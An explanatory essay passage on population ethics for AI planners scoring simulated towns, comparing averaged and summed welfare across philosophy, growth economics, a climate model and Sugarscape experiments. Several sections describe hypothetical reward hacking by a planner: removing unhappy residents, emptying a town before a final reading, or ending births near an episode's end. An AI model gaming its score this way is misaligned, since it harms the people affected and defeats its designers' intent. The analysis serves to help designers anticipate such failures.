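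Their other objection is more serious for a planner that controls when people are born. It involves three people, i, j and k, who exist in both outcomes.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | j at 21, k at 31 (average 26) | i at 11 | 37 |
| Outcome B | k at 30 | i at 10, j at 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Everyone is 1 point worse off in outcome B, but its score is 8 points higher. Delaying j's birth takes a below-average person out of the first group and puts an above-average person into the second, so both averages rise. B would score lower on a plain sum or a plain average over all three people. Tarsney and colleagues show that the problem affects any score that adds up the averages of several groups, as long as people can belong to different groups in different outcomes. For example, a designer who adds up the average happiness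 of each district in a town will reward the planner for moving people between districts, even if everyone hates moving.

### Adding people who suffer

An average can also improve when a planner adds people whose lives are worse than nothing. In Parfit's Hell Three, most people live in torment under sadistic tyrants, who promise truthfully that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. If ten people have a welfare of −100 each and have ten children at −90, the average rises from −100 to −95, but the sum falls from −1,000 to −1,900. The average principle implies that these people ought to have the children, which Parfit considers absurd.

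He also compares two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally severe agony for fifty years minus a day. The average favours the hell with ten million, because each person in it suffers one day less.

Both cases begin with a population that is already miserable. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) describes a related problem that can arise in a happy population. Its "Sadistic Conclusion" is that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, even though neither addition affects anyone else. Tarsney and colleagues show how a plain average leads to this conclusion. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9 (99/11), while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5 (102/12). The average therefore favours adding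 the one person whose life isn't worth living.

This happens because anyone below the average lowers it, even if their life is good, and two people who are somewhat below can lower it more than one person who is far below. If a town needs someone to clear its drains, for example, a planner might have to create either one overworked cleaner at −1 or two part-time cleaners at 1 each. It would create the overworked cleaner if its score were averaged, but the part-time cleaners if its score were summed, because they would add 2 points and the overworked cleaner would subtract 1.

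### How defenders of averaging reply

Rawls, Rescher and Broad regarded the average principle as better than the total principle, according to *Utilitarianism: the Classical Principle and the Average Principle*. One argument for the average principle asks what principle people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. They would prefer a small, happy population to a larger and less happy one, because each of them would be sure to be better off. Parfit replies that this argument lets them assume they will exist whatever they choose, which is like letting people assume they will be men when they choose a principle that disadvantages women.

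Grill also defends averaging by arguing that a huge total may come from people who are doing very well or from a vast number whose lives are barely worth living, and we can't tell which from the total alone. But a very high average, he argues, means that many people must be living great lives. He also thinks most of us hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives, but don't hope that there will be a great many of them.

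One complaint about averaging is that it may favour one happy hermit over a flourishing city. Grill suggests that the hermit's world may lack culture, diversity and complexity rather than welfare. He tests this by imagining exact copies of existing people. Anyone who thinks copies are worth less than new individuals must value something besides welfare. In a simulation, the planner may be able to make such copies. Copying every inhabitant, with enough resources to keep everyone as happy as before, would double a positive sum and leave the average unchanged. Someone who sees no point in the copies has a reason to prefer the average here, but not to let the planner remove people.

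Grill accepts that his own view leads to a version of the sadistic problem, so he concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future lives with positive welfare. People who already exist need some other treatment, because under averaging, helping any one of them would be worth only half as much if the population turned out to be twice as large as we had thought. Future lives with negative welfare also need separate treatment. Even this sympathetic account therefore doesn't support using an average as a planner's whole score.

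Pressman (2015) begins *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* by observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. This is a fair defence of a moral theory, but a designer also has to ask which of those implications a planner can bring about. A summed score leads to a huge population only if resources and the welfare formula allow it, while a snapshot average can reward removing the less happy residents of any town where happiness varies.

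### The empty town

The average welfare of an empty population is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A program that tries to calculate it will typically stop with an error or return a value that isn't a number, so the programmer has to decide what score an empty town gets. Total welfare doesn't have this problem, because the sum is 0 when there is no one to count. Philosophers often use 0 for the average as well, as Hurka does when he compares an empty future with a happy one.

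If the happiness meter runs from 0 to 100, scoring an empty town as 0 makes it as bad as the worst possible town with people in it, so the planner has no reason to empty a town where anyone is happy. But if every life the planner can bring about has negative welfare, 0 is the highest score available, and extinction is optimal whether the score is the sum or the average. For example, four inhabitants at −1, −2, −3 and −4 have a sum of −10 and an average of −2.5. Each time the planner removes the unhappiest one, both scores rise, the sum to −6, −3, −1 and then 0, and the average to −2, −1.5, −1 and then 0.

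The lives needn't be terrible for this to happen. A designer might subtract points for hunger, illness and poor housing but never add points for friendship or a good meal. The best possible life then scores 0, and any realistic life scores below 0. The choice of zero level therefore matters even when the score is an average, because it affects how populated towns compare with an empty one.

Other values for an empty town cause other problems. If an empty town scores −1,000, the planner will avoid extinction, but in a hopeless town it will keep one suffering inhabitant alive to avoid the penalty. If the program keeps reporting the last average it calculated, the planner can wait for the town's happiest day, remove everyone that night, and collect the same score for ever. A lifetime average also stays the same after the last person dies, which is why ending births can score so well.

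Under Grill's proposal, each score covers only the people born in one year, so a town full of happy people could score 0 for a year in which nobody was born. Grill thinks this is wrong and suggests averaging over a moving window of 31 years, so that a year would count as empty only if nobody was born in that year or in the fifteen years on either side of it.

### Discounting and the end of an episode

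Whether extinction is optimal also depends on how much the planner discounts the future. Suppose famine will keep everyone in a town at a happiness of −1 for the next ten steps, after which everyone will be at +1 for ever. An empty town scores 0 and can't be resettled. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the town's survival is worth about 81 points, so the planner should keep it going. With γ = 0.9, the later steps count for much less and survival is worth about −3, so the planner should empty the town at once. These figures use an averaged score, but a summed score leads to the same decision if the population is constant.

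Discounting also affects how the planner compares a long history with a short one. Hurka points out that without it, adding up snapshot averages leads to something like the repugnant conclusion over time, because a long enough history of people whose lives are barely worth living scores higher than a shorter history of very happy ones. In Grill's example, 5 billion years at a welfare of 1 score as much as 5 million years at 1,000. With discounting at γ = 0.99, an average of 1 for ever is worth only 100 points, while an average of 10 for eleven steps is worth about 105, so the planner would choose eleven good steps followed by extinction over a town that lasts for ever at 1.

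Many simulations run in episodes, which stop after a set number of steps or when some event occurs. If the episode stops when the last inhabitant dies, the planner receives no further reward, which affects the return in the same way as a reward of 0 at every later step. A programmer who ends the episode there to avoid dividing by zero therefore still gives extinction a value of 0. If every step brings a negative reward, the planner can raise its return by ending the episode early.

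The result changes again if the designer judges a run by its average reward per step instead of the total. Hurka considers a theory of this kind. If people have enjoyed at least 1,000 units a year throughout history but can expect only 900 from now on, the theory implies that humanity should die out, because every further year would lower the average. A planner that can end an episode by emptying the town would likewise score higher by stopping before its average fell. If the designer fixes the number of steps and counts steps with an empty town as 0, stopping early no longer helps.

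A fixed end has its own problem, because harm after the last step doesn't lower the planner's score. If the reward is a snapshot average, the planner can remove everyone except the happiest inhabitant just before the final reading. The town would starve without its farmers, but only after the episode ends. With a lifetime average, the fixed end discourages births instead. If people gain 1 point per step and live for 80 steps, a child born 10 steps before the end records a lifetime welfare of only 10. Any birth in the last 80 steps lowers the average, so the planner will stop births 80 steps before the end, even if the town is thriving.

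## Economic models that compute the best population

When the food supply is fixed, a new person eats but adds no food. In economic models of the best population size, new people also work, and many of these models let a planner save part of each harvest for later. The planner chooses both how much people consume and how many are born. The models are simple enough to solve exactly.

### Meade's condition

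Suppose N people produce a harvest of F(N) and share it equally, so that each gets c = F(N)/N. As Greaves explains, a newcomer now adds F′(N) units to the harvest as well as eating c, so the others lose only c − F′(N) units between them. With u′(c) again standing for the welfare that one more unit brings, the sum stops rising when the newcomer's welfare equals what the others lose:

u(c) = u′(c) · [c − F′(N)]

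Dividing both sides by u′(c) expresses the newcomer's welfare as an amount of food:

u(c) / u′(c) = c − F′(N)

The planner should therefore add people until a person's welfare, valued in food, equals the food that person eats minus the food they produce. The economist James Meade gave this reasoning in 1955, and Dasgupta later named it the Meade rule. If newcomers produce nothing, F′(N) is zero and the rule is the same as for a fixed supply.

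For example, suppose N people grow 200√N units of food a day, but the town has to spend 1,000 units a day repairing its canal. Welfare is ln(c).

| People | Units each | Welfare each | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.18 | 1.16 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 5.32 | 1.67 | 1,672 |
| 10,000 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 6,419 |
| 14,100 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 6,744 |
| 30,000 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 3,436 |

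Average welfare is highest at 100 people, and total welfare at about 14,100. In the larger town, a newcomer eats 1.61 units of food and grows 0.84, leaving 0.77 fewer units for the others. When each person eats 1.61 units, the newcomer's welfare of 0.48 is worth 0.77 units of food, so the two sides of Meade's condition are equal.

Work makes crowding worse when the planner maximizes total happiness. When newcomers grew nothing, the best share was 2.72 units. Here they grow part of what they eat, so each one takes less from the others, and the planner keeps adding people until the share falls to 1.61. If newcomers always grew everything they ate, any life above the zero level would raise the total, and the best population would have no limit.

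A planner that averages no longer wants a single inhabitant, who couldn't maintain the canal.

### Edgeworth's conjecture

Edgeworth conjectured that maximising total utility leads to a larger population and a lower standard of living than maximising the average. Marsiglio writes in *Reassessing Edgeworth's Conjecture when Population Dynamics is Stochastic* that Nerlove and colleagues later confirmed this for models that ignore the future.

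In the canal town, the average peaks at 100 people, where a newcomer eats 10 units and adds 10 to the harvest. The newcomer leaves the average unchanged but adds 2.3 points to the sum, so a planner that maximizes the sum keeps adding people even when each one leaves less food for the others. Greaves expects the same pattern wherever average welfare first rises with population, because small societies can't support specialists, and then falls through crowding and shortages. The sum then peaks at a larger but still finite population, provided that average welfare at its peak is above the zero level.

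### Choosing births over time

In 1969 Dasgupta studied a planner that chooses consumption and births at every moment to maximise discounted total welfare. Greaves illustrates the model with rice, which a community can eat this year or keep as seed for the next. More births mean more workers later, but also more people to share the seed.

The result depends on returns to scale. If doubling both the people and the seed doubles the harvest, the best population changes at a constant rate, and grows exponentially if that rate is positive. If doubling both less than doubles the harvest, as it must on a finite planet, the best population gradually approaches a constant size. The programmer of a simulated town may unintentionally choose between these cases when deciding whether to limit the size of the map.

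Without a limit of this kind, either score can give an extreme answer. In *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, Renström and Spataro find that under standard assumptions a summed score leads to the highest possible population growth rate and an averaged score to the lowest.

### Growth models that reverse the conjecture

Palivos and Yip (1993), in *Optimal-population size and endogenous growth*, reached the opposite conclusion to Edgeworth's. They found that the summed score leads to a smaller population and faster economic growth than the averaged score. In their model, output is proportional to capital, so the economy can grow forever. People value both consumption and having children, and population growth dilutes capital proportionally because each new person needs a share.

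Boucekkine and Fabbri (2010), in *Assessing the Parfit’s Repugnant Conclusion within a canonical endogenous growth set-up*, which became a journal article in 2013, use a similar model in which only consumption matters to people. Capital per person, z, and population, N, change as follows:

dz/dt = Az − c − μ(n)z

dN/dt = nN

A is the output from each unit of capital, n is the growth rate of the population, and μ(n) is the rate at which that growth dilutes capital per person. The planner chooses c and n to maximise

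∫ e^(−ρt) · N^γ · c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) dt

where ρ is the discount rate and σ measures how quickly returns to consumption diminish. Setting γ to 1 gives the summed score. Setting it to 0 gives a snapshot average at each moment, added up over time.

Boucekkine and Fabbri solve this exactly. The best n is constant over time and maximises γn/(1−σ) − μ(n). Consumption per person then grows at (A − μ(n) − ρ + γn)/σ. The table applies these formulas, with A at 2% and ρ at 3%, to an economy whose population can shrink by at most 1% a year (with no births) and grow by at most 3%. In the first two rows, μ(n) = n, so population growth dilutes capital in proportion. In the third, μ(n) = n² − 1.04n + 0.025, so population growth within this range adds to capital per person.

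| Case | Summed score: population, consumption per person | Averaged score: population, consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, growth dilutes capital | +3%, −2% | −1%, 0% |
| σ = 2, growth dilutes capital | −1%, −0.5% | −1%, 0% |
| σ = 2, growth adds to capital | +2%, +0.3% | +3%, −0.2% |

The first row fully matches Edgeworth's conjecture. It also fits Boucekkine and Fabbri's definition of the repugnant conclusion for a growing economy, in which the population rises forever while consumption per person falls. In the second row, both planners stop all births. In the third, the conjecture reverses, and the averaged score produces a growing population of ever poorer people. The planner using that score gives later generations no extra weight for being larger, so it saves less for them.

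In general, a higher γ raises the best rate of population growth when σ is below 1 and lowers it when σ is above 1. Boucekkine and Fabbri consider σ above 1 realistic. They find that the repugnant conclusion can't occur in that case if population growth dilutes capital in proportion, but can if moderate population growth helps the economy and the discount rate is high enough.

This apparently good news for designers who want to use a summed score comes from the welfare formula. When σ is 2, the formula gives −1/c, which is negative however much a person consumes. Every life therefore lowers the sum, as a miserable life would, and the planner chooses fewer people. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives 2√c, which is positive for anyone who consumes anything. Neither formula equals zero at a modest level of consumption.

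Growth economists can usually ignore where the zero level of welfare is set, because it makes no difference when the planner can't affect the population. Suppose instead that the planner chooses births and has 1,000 units of food to share equally. If a person who gets c units has a welfare of −1/c, total welfare is highest with the smallest population the rules allow. If that person's welfare is 1 − 1/c, the total is highest with 500 people. A programmer who takes a utility function from a growth model should check its sign before letting an AI control births.

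Other models give mixed results. Marsiglio reports that Razin and Yuen (1995), whose model includes a trade-off between the number of children and their education, supported Edgeworth's conjecture. Marsiglio's own model adds random shocks to the population. If the planner chooses births, the conjecture can hold only when σ is below 1. If the planner doesn't choose births, a summed score can still lead to slower economic growth than an averaged one, but only when σ is below 1 and the shocks are large. With σ at 0.5 and a population growing by 2% a year, the typical yearly shock would have to exceed 20% of the population. Shocks that large would be extraordinary in a country, but a simulated town of 25 people would have them if it typically gained or lost six people a year.

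An exhaustible resource can also reverse the usual result. Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, show that if the discount rate is low enough, a planner that gives more weight to population size may want fewer people today, presumably because people alive now use up resources that could support a larger number later. A designer who scores total happiness and barely discounts the future might therefore see a small population early in a run and wrongly conclude that the score doesn't favour growth.

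### A climate model run with both scores

*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compares the two scores in DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. In DICE, production causes emissions, which cause warming, which destroys part of later production. The planner sets a carbon price, which reduces emissions at a cost that falls mostly on people alive now. Such models normally maximise discounted total welfare. Scovronick and colleagues ran DICE this way, then again with the discounted sum of each period's average welfare.

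In both versions, the researchers set the population in advance, so the planner could not choose it. They used the United Nations' low, medium and high projections, extended beyond 2100, and a fourth path with an even smaller population. The comparison therefore shows how each score treats a given population, not how many people a planner would create.

Under the summed score, the best carbon price in 2025 was 85% higher with the high population projection than with the low one, but under the averaged score it was only 5% higher. Climate damage hurts more people when the future population is larger, and the sum includes each person's loss. A larger population affects the average only through the extra emissions it causes, which take decades to build up.

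Under both scores, the planner cut emissions sooner when the population was larger, so the optimal peak temperature was lower. This effect was stronger under the summed score. Under that score, switching between the low and high population projections changed the planner's policy about as much as switching between discount rates of 0.1% and 1.5% a year, a choice climate economists have argued about for years.

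Scovronick and colleagues also compared the values of the population paths themselves under the two scores, setting the medium path at 100 and applying the best climate policy for each.

| Score | High projection | Medium projection | Low projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Averaged | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |

A planner choosing among these paths would pick the high one to maximise the sum and the low one to maximise the average. The gain in the sum is enormous, but the average hardly differs between the paths, so even a small cost of changing birth rates could outweigh the gain in the average. Scovronick and colleagues point out that climate economists who recommend slower population growth are therefore relying on something like an averaged score, although their models maximise the sum.

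The result here also depends on the zero level. The runs set σ to 1.45. With that value, Boucekkine and Fabbri's formula would count every life as negative, so the sum would favour the low projection. DICE's formula must therefore include a constant that makes most lives count as positive.

### Does a larger population make people richer or poorer?

For an averaged score, the best population depends on whether extra people raise or lower everyone's welfare. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc compare two effects on income: more people leave less land and fewer minerals for each person, but they also produce more innovations. They find that the effect of innovation is larger. Natural resources earn less than 5% of the world's income, and this share has shown no trend over half a century in which the population doubled. If Eden and Kuruc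 are right, an averaged score could also favour a larger population, at least within the range of sizes they consider likely.

In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) test the common view that a shrinking population will reduce long-run warming. The effect looks small. With about 6 billion more people by 2200, warming would be around 4.25°C instead of 4.20°C, even if emissions per unit of output fell no faster than they otherwise would.

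In *There is no 'optimal' population size*, Umapathi and Gailey (2025) argue that a society's success depends on people's health, abilities and productivity, not on reaching a particular number of people. Their argument is compatible with Meade's condition, because better health and schooling change F(N) and therefore the best N. It also suggests that a planner might gain more by building a school than by adding or removing people.

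*Endogenous Education Duration, Fertility Choice, and Mortality* (Palokangas, 2026) models births, schooling and health spending together. In the model, population growth raises the risk of death through congestion, and longer schooling lowers that risk. When productivity depends on schooling, a tax on newborns isn't enough to bring about the best outcome. The same problem could arise in a simulated town where residents decide how many children to have and the planner can influence them only by taxing births.

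### What an exact optimum leaves out

These models give exact answers, but they are very sensitive to the curves that go into them. In one of Greaves's examples, multiplying one combination of constants by six raises the best population from 8 million to 10 billion. Nobody knows the right curves for the real Earth. *What is the optimal human population?*, which Cafaro wrote for The Overpopulation Project, gives Dasgupta's own estimate of the best human population as 500 million to 5 billion. But the designer of a simulation can often calculate the best population before training anything, because the curves are in the code.

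A learning system may still miss that optimum. In the canal town, 10,000 people produce 95% of the highest possible total, so the system might stop thousands of people short of the best population. If it starts with 20 people, whose entire harvest goes to the canal, it might never discover that a larger town can feed itself.

Most of these models also make welfare depend on consumption alone, and Greaves doubts that consumption covers everything that makes a life go well. The 14,100 people in the canal town suffer from crowding only because they have less to eat. Including noise and lack of space in the happiness formula might make the best population much smaller, while including friends and neighbours might make it even larger.

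## Experiments with artificial societies of utilitarian agents

Economic models of the best population assume that everyone is identical and that one planner sets the population's size. Agent-based models need neither assumption, because each inhabitant has its own position, food and lifespan, and the size of the population depends on who finds enough to eat and who has children. In one such model, every inhabitant chose its actions by a utilitarian rule, and these societies grew to more than three times the average size of selfish ones. The rule gave the agents no credit for births, so this growth must have come about differently from the crowding that a summed score can cause, although the two look alike.

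### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) to study how simple rules for individuals can produce the behaviour of a whole society. Its agents live on a grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off the west side reappears on the east. Many cells contain sugar, spice or both, which grow back after an agent takes them.

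At each step, an agent eats fixed amounts of sugar and spice from its stores and dies if it has too little of either. It also looks for food in the surrounding cells and moves to one of them. Two neighbouring agents have a child if both are fertile and have enough food, and each parent supplies part of the food this requires. Agents can also trade, lend, catch diseases and kill. An agent can attack only a poorer agent from another tribe, and it then takes the victim's cell and a limited amount of the victim's food. Agents that don't die of hunger, disease or an attack die of old age.

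In a successful run, the population rises until it is close to the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can sustain, although no rule sets a target. The carrying capacity depends on how much food grows and how agents share it. Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending raised it by 10% to 25%, presumably because an agent with plenty of sugar but no spice no longer had to starve. Kremer-Herman and Gupta, in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the model in 2023 and found an average rise of only about 3%, with a slight fall in a few runs. They suspect that Epstein and Axtell's book left out some of the original settings. A designer should therefore measure a simulated town's carrying capacity in the exact version that the planner will control.

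Following an experiment in the book, Kremer-Herman and Gupta shortened agents' fertile period by ten steps. The population then boomed and crashed for about three generations before it settled. The first agents had all reached fertile age at about the same time, so their births of children, and later their own deaths, were also clustered. The same thing happened in 16 of 20 further runs. In a world like this, a summed score could rise and fall steeply without the planner doing anything, and a designer who stopped the run during a boom would overrate the planner.

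### How a utilitarian agent chooses a move

By default, a Sugarscape agent moves to whichever cell offers it the most food straight away. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced this rule with a version of Bentham's procedure:

1. The agent lists the moves it can make.
2. For each move, it lists the agents that the move would affect most, including itself.
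3. It estimates how much happiness each of them would gain or lose.
4. It adds up these amounts and makes the move with the largest sum.

Happiness here means gains of sugar and spice. The happiness h that one agent gets from a move is

h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)]

The terms come from Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure or pain larger or smaller:

- c is certainty, or how likely the effect is.
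- p is propinquity, or how soon it would come.
- e is extent, or how many agents it would reach.
- i is intensity, or how strong it would be.
- d is duration, or how long it would last.
- e_f, i_f and d_f are estimates of extent, intensity and duration for whatever would follow later.
- γ is a discount factor, which Kremer-Herman and colleagues set to 0.5.

Bentham also listed fecundity, the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasure, and purity, the chance that it doesn't lead to pain. Neither has its own term, because the estimate of later happiness covers both. Bentham gave no formula for combining the items on his list, and adding intensity to duration is questionable. A pleasure of intensity 4 that lasts 3 steps would more naturally count as 12 (4 × 3) than as 7 (4 + 3).

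Suppose agent A can move to a rich cell or a poor one, leaving the other for its hungrier neighbour B, and p, e and e_f are 1 throughout. A is certain to get the cell it chooses, so its c is 1. B's c is 0.75, because another agent may reach the remaining cell first.

| A's move | A's happiness | B's happiness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rich cell | (4 + 3) + 0.5(2 + 2) = 9 | 0.75[(1 + 1) + 0.5(0 + 0)] = 1.5 | 10.5 |
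| Take the poor cell | (2 + 1) + 0.5(1 + 1) = 4 | 0.75[(6 + 4) + 0.5(2 + 2)] = 9 | 13 |

A takes the poor cell, because B gains 7.5 points and A loses only 5. With larger numbers, the same calculation can lead an agent to starve so that its neighbours can eat, or to kill one neighbour to benefit several others.

*The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, a 2024 companion paper by Kremer-Herman and Gupta, says that the program also divides the sum by the number of agents in the neighbourhood. This turns the sum into an average but, as with any fixed population, it doesn't affect an agent's choice if the number is the same for every move it compares.

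### The experiment and its results

Kremer-Herman and colleagues compared four kinds of society. In one, agents followed the original rule and took the most food they could get. In the other three, agents used the happiness equation. Egoists counted only their own happiness, altruists counted only other agents' happiness, and utilitarians counted everyone's equally.

Each run began with 50 diseases and 250 agents from three tribes, scattered at random. It lasted 5,000 steps, or at least fifty lifetimes, since no agent could live more than 100 steps. The researchers generated 500 starting conditions and ran each under all four rules. The program is deterministic, so any difference between two runs from the same start comes from the rule.

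Every kind of society lost many of its agents at first. Some agents started on barren land, others were ill, and the tribes were mixed, so killing a neighbour was often the most rewarding move. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call this the "murderous period". More than half of the egoist, altruist and original societies collapsed, while almost all the utilitarian ones survived. The companion paper tested three of the rules from 100 starting conditions. In 2025, Kremer-Herman and Jiang tested them again from 200 starting conditions in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, using a newer version of the program.

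| Rule | Extinct, 100 starts (2024) | Extinct, 200 starts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 67% | 41.5% |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0% |
| Egoist | 62% | 44.5% |

The altruist and egoist rates are much lower in the later paper, so the exact figures may depend on details of the program. The utilitarian rule has an advantage in both papers.

In the 500-start experiment, the utilitarian population settled at more than three times the average population under any other rule. In the 2025 runs, it was nearly 1,200. Utilitarian agents also died at an older age and had enough food stored to survive longer without finding more. Their societies had more total wealth, but less wealth per agent and a slightly higher death rate.

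The population figure overstates how crowded a utilitarian society was compared with a living egoist one, because the average includes every extinct society as a population of zero. With 62% of egoist societies extinct, the utilitarian average would be about 2.6 times the egoist average even if the surviving egoist societies were as large as the utilitarian ones. Extinction doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Kremer-Herman and colleagues also compared only the survivors and found that non-utilitarian societies were still significantly smaller.

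### Why utilitarian agents were poorer

Greedy agents try to accumulate food, so the survivors among them were unsurprisingly rich. Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue that this wealth came at the expense of the many agents who died and the many societies that died out, which the average doesn't include. Altruists became rich in a different way. Most of them gave up their lives for others early on, and the few who remained gathered in single-tribe groups, where nobody could attack them and they had little competition for food.

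Egoist societies had more wealth on average than utilitarian ones, so a score based on average wealth would rank them higher, for the same reason that a snapshot average can reward removing people. Such a score also wouldn't reflect how well the poorer agents lived. A few large fortunes can raise average wealth without limit, but an agent can't use food that would outlast its maximum lifespan. Kremer-Herman and colleagues therefore also measured how many more steps each agent could live on its current stores, given its appetite and maximum age. Utilitarian agents were better off by this measure.

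The death rate is harder to interpret. Kremer-Herman and colleagues explain that an agent facing death counts as very unhappy in its neighbours' calculations, but the neighbours' combined gains may outweigh that unhappiness. Some agents also chose to die and leave their wealth to others. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this is unsettling and a key criticism of Bentham's theory, but they wanted to test the theory as he proposed it.

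These sacrifices can't be the whole explanation. In a population of constant size, the share of agents that die at each step is one divided by the average lifespan. If agents live for 60 steps on average, one in sixty dies at each step, so longer lives should go with a lower death rate. The averages may include extinct societies, in which nobody is left to die. The companion paper, which left out deaths from old age, found remarkably few deaths per step in utilitarian societies.

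### How much agents must care about others

The original experiment compared only complete selfishness, complete selflessness and equal concern. To test intermediate levels, Kremer-Herman and colleagues gave each agent a selfishness factor s. The agent multiplies its own happiness by s and everyone else's by 1 − s, then adds the results. An altruist has an s of 0, a utilitarian 0.5 and an egoist 1. They ran all 500 starting conditions for each value of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and every agent in a society had the same s.

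Survival was almost certain when s was between 0.05 and 0.85. In the companion paper's figures, this changes abruptly at the ends of the scale.

| Selfishness factor | Extinct societies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.76–0.80 | 1% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 21% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56% |
| 1 | 62% |

A pure altruist will walk to its death to spare its neighbours a slight inconvenience, because it gives no weight to its own life. Even a weight of 0.01 usually prevents this. Agents can also be fairly selfish before anything goes wrong, perhaps because each has several neighbours. In the two-cell example, A leaves the rich cell to B as long as s is below 0.6. If three neighbours each had as much to gain as B, A would give up the cell as long as s was below about 0.82.

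The median population also stayed roughly level until s reached about 0.8. Almost any mixture of concern for oneself and for others therefore led to large populations, even when agents weren't maximising a sum in which everyone counts equally.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues then mixed egoists and utilitarians in the same society. When at least 40% of the starting agents were utilitarian, more than half of the societies ended with more agents than they began with. At 60%, about three quarters did. Average wealth per agent hardly changed until the utilitarian share reached about 40%, then began to fall.

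In their 2025 follow-up, Kremer-Herman and Jiang let each agent's selfishness change. It rose by 0.01 if the agent's stores would last less time than they would have a step earlier, and fell by 0.01 otherwise. Agents that began as egoists became much less selfish, settling at about 0.52, and only 26 of their 200 societies died out, compared with 89 when egoists couldn't change. Agents that began as altruists settled at about 0.25, and extinctions fell from 83 to 61. The utilitarians did slightly worse when they could change, losing 13 societies instead of none, because their selfishness dropped too far during the murderous period.

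Kremer-Herman and Jiang report that the adaptable egoists were 1.6 times as happy as the fixed ones. But their graphs give every extinct society a happiness of 0, which could account for nearly all of the improvement. Because 174 societies survived instead of 111, the average would rise by a factor of 1.57 even if no living agent were any happier. The average would also rise if a society with happiness below 0 went extinct, just as it would if an unhappy town emptied and scored 0.

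### Is this overpopulation?

Unlike a planner with a summed score, the agents in these experiments get no credit for new lives. Kremer-Herman and Gupta explain in the companion paper that an agent uses its decision rule only to choose where to move. Births then happen automatically whenever two suitable agents are next to each other with enough food. Where agents move therefore affects how many children they have, but they never decide whether to have one.

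If agents used the happiness equation to decide whether to have children, it would discourage births, because it measures gains of food and parents have to give food up. The child's gains would not count, because an agent making a move considers only the effects on agents that already exist. If the list of affected agents included the child, and the child's starting store were the food its parents gave up, as in the 1996 model, the parents' loss and the child's gain would cancel out. Any food the child later found could then make the birth worthwhile, so adding the child to the list could make the equation favour births.

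The agents also don't add up happiness for the whole society. Each considers only a few neighbours and the near future, and a discount factor of 0.5 halves the weight of even the near future. If a thousand moves together lead to overcrowding fifty steps later, no agent takes it into account. A planner with a summed score would, and it would also count the welfare of everyone the crowding brought into existence. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what such a planner would do.

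The better explanation for the larger populations is that agents who considered their neighbours killed fewer of them and left food for those who needed it most. More agents lived long enough to have children and had the resources to do so, so the population came closer to the carrying capacity. Agents also lived longer and had more food in reserve relative to their needs, although life near that limit could in principle be miserable. Average wealth fell, but otherwise this doesn't look like a large population of lives barely worth living.

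The experiments' measures of success would make real overcrowding hard to notice, though. In the survival tables, a society counts as "better" if it ends with more agents than it began with, even if everyone became hungrier. Kremer-Herman and colleagues also describe a large population as a strong sign of success. They switched off pollution, which in Sugarscape permanently slows the growth of food wherever agents gather or eat it. Without pollution, land always recovers, and a large population can't ruin it for later generations.

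The 2025 papers add a separate happiness reading that would be riskier as a planner's score. Kremer-Herman and Jiang describe five parts, covering combat, family, health, friends and wealth, each between −1 and 1. The family part rises with the number of living children and mates, and falls when a relative is ill or dies. Utilitarian agents averaged just over 2 out of a possible 4. The agents don't act on this reading, and Kremer-Herman and Jiang leave decisions based on happiness or reproduction to future work. If a planner added up the readings, a birth could raise the total both by adding the child's reading and by raising its parents' readings. A birth could also raise the average, since the parents' readings might rise enough to offset a child who is less happy than average.

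### What a birth costs

Greedy agents given free food reached even larger populations than utilitarian agents did. In their 2025 paper *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski compared utilitarian agents with greedy ones that received a universal basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice at every step. They varied the number of tribes, which affects how many neighbours an agent can attack, and how much extra food an attacker could take. Each cell in the table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

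| Tribes | Limit on stolen food | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

The basic income prevented most extinctions when killing brought little reward but was much less effective when attackers could take more, while the utilitarian societies survived every time.

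With four tribes and a limit of 2, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski found that greedy societies with a basic income had the largest average population, even though 25 of them had died out and counted as zero. Utilitarian societies were smaller but happier. They suggest that the greedy societies grew larger because free food made it easier for agents to have children.

A basic income also raises the carrying capacity, because the payments add food that the land doesn't have to grow. If an agent eats three units of each food per step and receives one of each, the land has to supply only two, so the same harvest can support 50% more agents. Agents that need only one unit of each could live on the payments alone, and food would never limit their number because each new agent would receive its own supply. A programmer who added the payments to prevent hunger might not notice that in this case they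 also remove the limit on population growth.

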